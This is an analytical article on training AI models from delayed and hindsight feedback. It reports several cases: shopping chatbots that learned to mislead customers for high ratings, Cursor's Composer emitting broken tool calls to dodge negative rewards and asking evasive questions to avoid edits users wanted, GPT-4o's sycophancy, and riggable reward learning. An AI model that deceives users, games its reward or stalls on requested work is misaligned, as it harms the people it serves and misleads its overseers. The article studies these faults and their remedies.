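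True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the item failed the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. The researchers rescaled satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1 as well. They trained the chatbots in two ways. PPO first trains a reward model on the preference pairs and then trains the chatbot against it, while DPO trains the chatbot on the pairs directly. For Llama-2-7B in the shopping task the results were:

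| Training method | When the judge gave its verdict | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | At once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their one requirement, and they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. When models were trained on immediate judgments, ratings rose throughout training while true utility fell. The harm was greater with PPO than with DPO, which fits the earlier finding that models learn to exploit a fixed reward model.

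The third row of the table tests the claim about imperfect simulators. The small model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one, but most of the improvement remained. Hindsight training cut the satisfaction rating by more than half, so developers who looked only at that rating would still have preferred the misleading chatbot.

Training on shopping alone also changed the models' behaviour on other tasks, though by less. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 on average before training, 0.43 after training on immediate verdicts and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

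### Two hundred shoppers

To test whether people would react like the simulated customers, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online for ten shopping scenarios, with 20 people in each. Half of the participants talked to a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate verdicts, and half to one trained on partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

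| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were nearly equal, so the developers could not have used them to determine which chatbot served people better. Once participants knew the outcome, their ratings of the first chatbot fell by more than a point, while their ratings of the second hardly changed.

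Liang and colleagues call the last row the "regret rate". It is the share of users who regretted a decision, measured by whether buyers kept or returned the item. This differs from a learner's regret, which compares the learner's total loss with that of the best fixed option. If a customer leaves without buying because the chatbot failed to mention a suitable television, the chatbot has served that customer badly, but the customer returns nothing and so does not add to the regret rate.

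The study also found that immediate ratings predicted true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), but had no significant correlation with it for the one trained on immediate verdicts (p = 0.47). How informative a provisional verdict is therefore depends on what the system has learned from earlier ones. The bounds for provisional verdicts do not account for this dependence.

The participants received a flat payment of $1.10 and made no real purchases. The chatbots' answers were prepared in advance, so each chatbot's results rest on its answers in ten scenarios. The very small p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the rating after the outcome, probably overstate how much the study reveals about other products. The simulations used 1,200 test cases and their results were in the same direction, which makes the main result more believable than the human study alone would.

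### What the simulation leaves out

The table of features shows whether the television has an 8K screen. For advice about a career, an illness or the design of a program, a simulator would have to predict the outcome. If its world model predicted badly, the judgments would be bad and nothing would correct them later. The horizon was also short, since participants learned within minutes whether the item had the feature and nobody simulated a television that failed after a year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simulated query may not capture processes with several stages.

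The study used small models, so it does not show how larger ones would behave. A more capable chatbot might have less need to mislead because it could find better options, but it might also mislead more convincingly. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models do.

The simulated judge agreed with the majority of 30 human participants in all ten scenarios where the researchers compared them. Ten scenarios are too few to establish an agreement rate, since a judge that agreed with people only 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time.

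Partial hindsight can also fail to penalize advice that hides a better option, as one of the researchers' examples shows. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, while the listing for option C did not specify. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended option A as the only suitable one. The customer bought it, and the outcome looked good because partial hindsight gave the judge no information about option B. By the paper's measure the utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, and the feedback did not discourage the chatbot from hiding the cheaper model. Rejected code leaves the same gap because it never runs. Oracle hindsight would expose the omission, but real customers seldom have that information.

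Developers could ask users for their later judgments instead of simulating them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings collected during an interaction can mislead when its consequences come later, and proposes gathering users' judgments over time.

### Real outcomes from questions that have resolved

Real outcomes are free of a simulator's errors, but waiting for them increases regret. Researchers who train language models to forecast events can use real outcomes without waiting. A model's knowledge stops at some date, so developers can ask it to forecast an election held after that date and, if they already know who won, score the forecast immediately. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) say that one reason to train this way is that waiting for events is slow. They generated about 52,000 questions from 248,000 news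 articles.

The usual score is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The forecaster's expected score has slope 2(p − q) with respect to its forecast p, where q is the probability it believes. The score is lowest at p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting its honest probability. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The forecaster cannot improve its score by making the event sound more likely, because the forecast does not affect whether the event happens.

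*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an early experiment, trained models on 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions. Seven combined runs of the best model reached a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) kept the verdict separate from the forecast. A second language model with fixed weights read later news and decided whether each event had happened, without seeing the forecasts. Its mistakes therefore added noise to the verdicts, but the forecaster could not exploit them.

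The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions with horizons from days to several weeks. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule. They tested the model on another 500 questions made in the same way and on 293 written by people for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus questions | Brier score, generated questions |
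|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Median of seven forecasts from that model | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |

Before training, the model did barely better than always predicting 50%. Turtel and colleagues trained only on events that had already resolved and did not test a system that learns from outcomes while in use.

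One outcome can also be used to judge several forecasts. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved, searching the news available on each date, and scored each forecast against the result. They obtained 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events on Polymarket, a betting market. The multi-outcome Brier score, where 0 is best and 2 is worst, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Training on forecasts from several dates worked better than training on forecasts from one.

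They also found that a common training step can distort a correct verdict. The method samples a group of forecasts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Many versions then divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For forecasts near 80%, the Brier score varies about four times as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens, so dividing by that variation shrinks the lesson from the surprising outcome to a quarter of its size. Under their formula, a forecaster that should report 80% is pulled towards

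0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4) = 94%

This figure comes from applying their formula and does not appear in the paper. Leaving out the division removes the distortion. Turtel and colleagues also leave it out, as does *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which compares five reward functions on one model.

Using old outcomes in place of new ones risks leakage, in which the model finds or remembers the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates questions that resolved before the model's knowledge cutoff, whose answers the model may recall, from those that resolved later. Search can also leak answers. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested search services that offer to hide pages published after a given date. One removed every page it had dated too late but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. With such a filter, a Gemini model scored 0.080, far better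 than the betting market did on live evidence. Without leaked evidence, none of the tested models beat the market. Chandak and colleagues avoid live search altogether, and their model forecast worse when they skipped the step that removes hints of the answer from the questions.

Leakage also makes small differences between forecasters hard to interpret. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model was trained to gather its own evidence on more than 2,100 resolved questions. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That gap is too small to rank the two, though the trained model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

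Forecasts are easier to train on than advice because the outcome is the same whatever the model answered. Developers can score any forecast against an old result, so a forecaster has full-information feedback. Advice changes what the user does, and a log of customers who bought option A does not show how option B would have served them. An adviser trained on old records would get only bandit feedback, limited to the advice an earlier adviser gave. A forecast can have the same problem if people act on it, as when a public prediction of a bank's failure leads customers to withdraw their money.

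Settings where agents act while outcomes are still settling are closer to online training. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events. After each simulated day, a process adds the agent's past commitments, the settled outcomes and the number of false alarms to the material the agent reads. This informs the agent about its record without changing its weights.

### Whether a learner can steer its later verdict

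Knowing the outcome makes a judge harder to mislead, but a learner might still influence how the judge evaluates that outcome. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn what their reward is while they pursue it.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, so the child would do better if the answer were "banker". Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what the parents would say.

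| What the parents would answer | Reward the child expects to learn by asking the mother | By asking the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
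| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the last row the child chooses the verdict by choosing whom to ask. A process is riggable if the learner's behaviour can change the reward function it expects to end up with. In the first row, either parent reveals the same fact, so asking is a way of finding something out. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, which they define by

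P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all possible worlds μ

Here R is a reward function and h is the full record of what the agent did and saw. The world the agent is in determines the right reward, and h matters only as evidence about which world that is.

In the middle row, the child cannot make "banker" more likely on average, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the verdict. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that this can be a serious problem. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each side still has a 50% chance of being the one rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap the rewards and then lose.

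Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because evidence about a fixed fact cannot, on average, shift what the agent expects that fact to be. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, with the same average reward after every record and therefore the same best behaviour. In the middle row, the matching process assigns a reward of 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor to a world where both parents say "banker", and 1/2 × banker + 1/2 × doctor to a world where they disagree. After the mother says "banker", the rewards in the two remaining worlds average to the banker reward. The theorem also applies to the chess game, so its bad policy is optimal under some uninfluenceable process, which means a verdict that the learner cannot influence may still reward the wrong thing.

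Another theorem shows that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to take an action that is certain to be worse under all of them. In the last row of the table, for example, suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whatever the right career is. The child still asks her, because that gives a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father gives 1.

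The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid containing the two parents, a pile of money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one, which was rewarded according to what it would have learned by following a fixed default plan. The default was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

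| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner did | Its reward by the correct standard | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Walked to the mother to hear the answer, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", for certain | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
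| Both the same, either equally likely | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second case, the ordinary learner could predict what its parents would say and avoided asking them. Its reward therefore stayed an even mixture of the two careers, under which the money was worth 5.

The counterfactual construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with a reward written on a slip of paper in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever somebody will write there in an hour can write the note itself, but it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if its goal is to maximise what that person would have written if the agent had never been switched on.

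In a hindsight review, the assistant may affect the outcome, which is its job, but must not affect the standard by which the reviewer judges that outcome. Suppose that changes to one part of a codebase go to a reviewer who finds every fault, and changes to another part go to one who finds a quarter of them. The assistant can then choose its reviewer by choosing where to put its code, which makes the process riggable. Picking one of the two reviewers at random for each change, with equal probability, would fix this. If 20% of the code is faulty, the reviews would record 12.5% on average, which is too low, but the assistant could not change that figure by putting its code elsewhere.

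The quality of a review depends on the evidence as well as the reviewer. If reviewers learn of failures only from error logs, code that logs fewer errors will look better after four weeks. Reviewers therefore need at least one source of evidence that the assistant's work cannot suppress.

Liang and colleagues' simulation meets the main condition, since it fixes each customer's requirement before the conversation starts. A review that asks real customers a month later may not meet it, because a chatbot could persuade a customer that an 8K screen was never important, and the customer might then sincerely rate the purchase highly. Recording customers' needs before they receive advice would help. Asking what they would have wanted without the advice comes closer to the counterfactual construction, but nobody can observe the answer.

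Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Revising verdicts in light of experience is such a process if reviewers can change their criteria as well as their findings. Developers can prevent reviewers from rigging the process this way by fixing the criteria in advance, but then they cannot correct a criterion that turns out to be bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a process can be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

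Their agents know how they will learn their reward and plan accordingly. Most language-model training rewards each output separately and gives the model no credit for influencing later reviews of other outputs. But an output can influence its own later review without the model planning it. The chatbot in Liang and colleagues' experiment did not need to plan a deception, because training reinforced the conversations that won good ratings, and many of those contained false claims. Training on a late verdict would likewise reinforce anything in the output that made the later review more favourable.

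## Two products trained on their users' reactions

Two companies have trained models on the reactions of real users and published accounts of what went wrong. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer several times a day while developers use it. OpenAI followed a slower process for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It trained on stored feedback, tested the result and released it. Only Cursor's case is strictly online training. In both cases, evidence that the users' reactions had misled the training came later than the reactions themselves.

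### From a reaction to a new model

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small model that suggests code as a developer types. The developer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

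0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever the chance is below 25%. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. If the second figure is a relative change, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the accept rate rose almost entirely because the model stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected.

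Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. Tab therefore handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests during each step. Cursor tries to shorten the cycle because its training formula (the policy gradient) averages over the actions of the model being trained. After an update, the old suggestions come from a slightly different model, so the formula no longer holds exactly.

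Composer does longer work than Tab. It reads files, edits them and runs commands at a developer's request. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described its cycle:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Software turns billions of tokens (word fragments) of these interactions into reward signals.
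3. The training system calculates an adjustment to all the model's weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues consider a developer much harder to simulate than a developer's computer, and training on real use avoids the errors of a simulated user.

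Live training has drawbacks of its own. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, calls it inefficient because each step has to be very large and the processors stand idle for long periods. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, adds that a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times in a simulation and compare the results, whereas a real user provides one attempt. Strange results also do more harm in live use, where they spoil somebody's work instead of just wasting some computing time. Cursor therefore uses live training only to improve a model that is already good, since nobody would use a bad one and it would collect no feedback.

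### How late each signal arrives

| Signal | When it arrives | What Cursor reports using it for |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts or rejects a Tab suggestion | Almost at once | Tab's reward |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | With the user's next message | Measure in a test of Composer |
| Composer's edit persists in the codebase | After a wait that Cursor does not state | Measure in a test of Composer |
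| Persisting code turns out to be faulty | Possibly weeks later | Nothing |

Jackson and colleagues say users usually respond within an hour of an edit. They do not publish the full reward, and Cassano declined to describe the reward signal on the podcast, so it is unclear whether the reward includes the two Composer measures.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by randomly assigning them to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. It reported that edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. It gave no sample sizes or margins of error, and it is unclear whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points.

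Persistence is a better verdict than acceptance, since a developer may accept an edit and delete it ten minutes later. It is still provisional, because faulty code persists until somebody notices the fault. A final verdict that took four weeks would be of little use to Cursor, which trains fully or almost fully on data from the current model. At the fastest rate of release, one checkpoint every five hours, the model that wrote the edit would be about 134 checkpoints old by then. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

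Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive later as Composer takes on longer tasks in the background, because users will return only every few hours or less often. They also expect the feedback to be clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Cassano expects longer tasks to lengthen the interval between versions again.

### Two faults in Composer's reward

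Composer acts by issuing tool calls, which are formatted commands such as "read this file". Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

The model doesn't have to plan this, as a small calculation (not Cursor's) shows. Suppose that on a hard task the model either attempts an edit, which succeeds 20% of the time, or emits a broken call. Success earns 1 and failure −1, so an attempt earns −0.6 on average. If b is the probability of a broken call, the policy gradient changes the log-odds of one, ln(b/(1 − b)), in proportion to

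b(1 − b) × (reward for a broken call − average reward for an attempt)

A discarded example adds nothing to the update, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. The difference in brackets is then 0 − (−0.6) = 0.6, so broken calls become more common. This happens even though the software never trains on a broken call, because it keeps making attempts less likely and broken calls are the only alternative.

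Cursor's remedy was to keep the broken calls and treat them as negative examples. In the sketch, a broken call now gets a reward of −1, which is 0.4 less than an attempt gets on average, so the habit shrinks at two thirds of the speed at which it grew. If it took 100 updates to form, it takes 150 to return to its old level. On a task that the model never solves, an attempt also gets −1, so no update reduces the habit.

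The second fault concerned edits. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Tab similarly gets a reward of 0 for silence, but Cursor wants Tab to stay silent when it is unsure, whereas a developer who has asked Composer for a change usually wants the change. Cursor does want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues do not explain, meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. They say the rate of editing falls steeply without intervention.

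A measure like persistence could hide this fault. In an invented example, 60 of 100 requests are easy and 90% of the edits for them persist, while the other 40 are risky and 50% persist. If the model makes an edit for every request, 74 of its 100 edits persist. If it answers half the risky requests with questions instead, 64 of its 80 edits persist. The share rises from 74% to 80%, although users get ten fewer lasting edits. A second measure, such as the number of edits per request, would reveal the drop.

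Jackson and colleagues report catching the question-asking through monitoring, then modifying the reward to stabilise the behaviour. They do not say how they discovered the broken calls. They also do not say whether, in either case, they returned to an earlier checkpoint, corrected old examples or relied on later training cycles to remove the behaviour. "Stabilise" could mean that the editing rate recovered or only that it stopped falling.

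Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* later described a method that could correct a specific habit more directly. One mistake in a long task barely changes the final reward. Cursor's example is a call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls. The training software inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model, without the hint, towards those changed probabilities at that step only. Cursor used this method while training Composer 2.5 but does not present it as a way to repair faults learned in live use, so its value for that purpose is unknown.

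Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in live training than in simulation, where it only produces a higher score. In their view, real users notice when their work does not get done, so each attempted cheat becomes a kind of bug report. The paper adds that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. The argument is reasonable for a broken tool call, which leaves the user with nothing, but weaker for faults that users like.

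### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with the fifth major update to GPT-4o since the model's launch in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI's developers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and tested that. Among other changes, the fifth update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and drew more on fresher data and on ChatGPT's memory of each user.

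The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it sought users' approval at the expense of honest or useful answers. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

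An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If users' reactions have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w overall and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w. The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below about 0.43. Now suppose w starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.15. With either change alone, w is 0.35 and the honest answer still scores higher, 0.695 to 0.64. With both, w is 0.5 and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, a problem that testing each change separately could not have revealed.

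OpenAI also tested the combined model. It found no cause for concern on its standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried the model in a randomised test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Its managers weighed the good results against the testers' doubts and released the model. A week later, OpenAI called that decision wrong.

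The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch could have made the service unstable. OpenAI thus recognised the fault about three days after the release began and removed it after about five. The product had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account.

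OpenAI does not explain why it restored the old model instead of retraining the new one, but it could restore the old model without knowing what had gone wrong. Four days after the rollback began, OpenAI was still giving only an early assessment of the cause. It had changed several things at once, so it couldn't be sure that removing the thumbs-up signal would be enough, and checking a retrained model would have required a sycophancy test that did not yet exist.

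There were also no obvious labels to correct. A thumbs-up accurately recorded that a user liked an answer, and the mistake was to treat this as evidence that the answer was good for the user. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which would bring its judgments closer to the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues studied. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and users' reactions look good.

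### What people outside OpenAI found

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's published specification for model behavior already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler writes that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, but that the lack of tests is only part of what happened. He also asks what such tests would have shown and whether ChatGPT is really fixed.

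OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but The New York Times later reported that the warnings had been clearer than that. According to The Decoder, a news site that summarised the Times investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had judged the new version, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management released it because users in the randomised test came back more often. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. If the report is right, OpenAI had an expert judgment before the release but gave more weight to users' return rate, a faster and larger signal.

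The problem also started before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, write that in March Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version that OpenAI restored dated from March, and The Decoder reports that it had problems with sycophancy too, so restoring it removed what the April update had added but left the earlier fault in place.

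*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit that tested chatbots through the interface ordinary users see, found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than the earlier ChatGPT-4o and disagreed with users more often. ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and, across all the conversations, was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. The audit cannot show whether thumbs-up data caused the remaining sycophancy, since many parts of training could produce it.

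The same audit found that results for GPT-5 go out of date. Its researchers tested the model through the API in early October and saw the reverse of the behaviour that another benchmark, Spiral-Bench, had recorded in mid-August. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both tests.

### A fault that took months to trace

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes another faulty training signal, this time with a mostly harmless result. OpenAI reported that its models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched the previous November, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when the habit had become much more common.

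Most of the goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. It accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for a playful style. An audit compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and the reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

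The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop contributed, in which the reward favoured some answers containing goblins, the model wrote more such answers, and developers used some of the model's answers as examples for further training. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

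OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered training data containing creature words. Withdrawing the personality quickly reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers, without any change to the model. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI reports no retraining to remove the habit. In Codex, its coding tool, it added an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning creatures, which suppresses the habit but leaves it in the weights. It also published a command for users who want to remove the instruction.

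### Fixing the reward, fixing the labels and restoring the model

| Fault | Remedy | Behaviour already learned |
|---|---|---|
| Composer's broken tool calls | Cursor counted them as negative examples | Cursor does not say |
| Composer's evasive questions | Cursor changed the reward for edits | Editing rate "stabilised" |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | OpenAI changed the system prompt, then restored the previous model | Removed, except for what the previous model had too |
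| Goblins in GPT-5.5 | OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the data and added an instruction | Still present, suppressed in Codex |

Of the three remedies, only fixing the reward dealt with the source of new errors, and it suited Cursor because Composer keeps training. Every later cycle uses the new reward, so the old habit can fade, though the sketch of the broken calls shows that it may fade slowly or, on some tasks, not at all. If a model has finished training, correcting the reward has no effect until the developers train it again or train a successor.

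Fixing the labels means changing the verdicts on stored examples, and none of these accounts describes a company doing so on a large scale. OpenAI's filter removed examples with creature words instead of improving them. For Composer, old examples are of limited use even with corrected verdicts, because they come from earlier versions of the model. If the current model takes an action 10% of the time and the old one took it 50%, each old example of that action would need a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. These weights become extreme as the versions drift apart. Corrected labels are more useful where training reuses stored data, as in advertising or in the examples that passed the goblins on to GPT-5.5.

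Restoring an earlier model was the only remedy that removed a learned fault completely and at once, though any faults the earlier model had would remain. It worked for GPT-4o because OpenAI noticed the problem within three days and lost only one update's improvements. OpenAI took about four months to trace the goblins, and by then restoring a version from before the rise would have meant giving up everything since GPT-5.1. Cursor would lose little by restoring an earlier version of Composer if it noticed a fault within a day or two, since versions may be only five hours apart. It would have to correct the reward first, or the restored model would learn the same habit again.

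Restoring an earlier version of a model does not remove the text that the faulty version has already written. Developers who reuse the faulty version's answers as training examples also have to find those answers and filter them out, or later models can learn the same fault from them.

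## Low-stakes alignment and the delay before retraining

Cursor and OpenAI both corrected their models after users had already encountered the faults. This is acceptable only if little can go wrong before the correction. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined such situations as low-stakes: any small number of decisions matters very little, so only the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it is important.

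Christiano argues that developers in this setting mainly need a good training objective. When the system's work changes, it may perform badly for a while, but retraining on the new decisions will adapt it, and the harm in between is small because each decision is small. He does not claim the setting is safe. Even in a society whose safeguards slow every large change, AI systems could do great harm through thousands of small steps that nobody understands. The definition also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

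### The goal and the argument for it

In the definition, U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system takes action y at step t and acts as an aligned system would at every later step. The bound ρ is the largest difference that a single action can make to U[t]. The latency k is the number of steps before new data can affect the system, so a model that decides at step t + k can have trained on everything up to step t. With k = 1, the system has learned from every earlier decision when it makes the next one. The delay d used for late verdicts equals k − 1.

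The goal is for the system's total utility over T decisions to fall short of an aligned model's by at most order ρk√T. The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining affects it, and the guarantee is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

Christiano proves a version of this for k = 1. Let y[t] be the action the system takes and a[t] the action of an aligned model that is about as capable. Then

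U[t+1](a[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])

because both sides describe the same course of events, in which the system takes its actual actions up to step t and aligned ones from then on. (If chance intervenes between the two steps, the equality holds on average.) Adding up the losses from the individual decisions therefore cancels everything except the two ends:

Σ (U[t](a[t]) − U[t](y[t])) = U[1](a[1]) − U[T](y[T])

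The right-hand side is the utility of being aligned throughout minus the utility the system actually achieved. Here is the sum for three suggestions by the coding assistant, with invented utilities:

| Suggestion | Expected utility if this and all later suggestions are aligned | Expected utility after the actual suggestion, if all later ones are aligned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
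| 2 | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| 3 | 97 | 95 | 2 |

The losses add up to 100 − 95 = 5. Each is at most ρ, so the run is a series of small, separate decisions, which regret bounds cover. If the developers train by gradient descent on an unbiased estimate of U[t], the losses are convex, and the aligned model is a fixed target, then the total loss is of order ρ√T. Christiano thinks the case where k is above 1 is basically the same.

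### What the argument assumes

The developers must be able to compute U[t] exactly. Christiano grants that nobody can, and this section later describes how he relaxes the assumption. The system must also sometimes act at random, because the utility of an action it never takes would be undefined.

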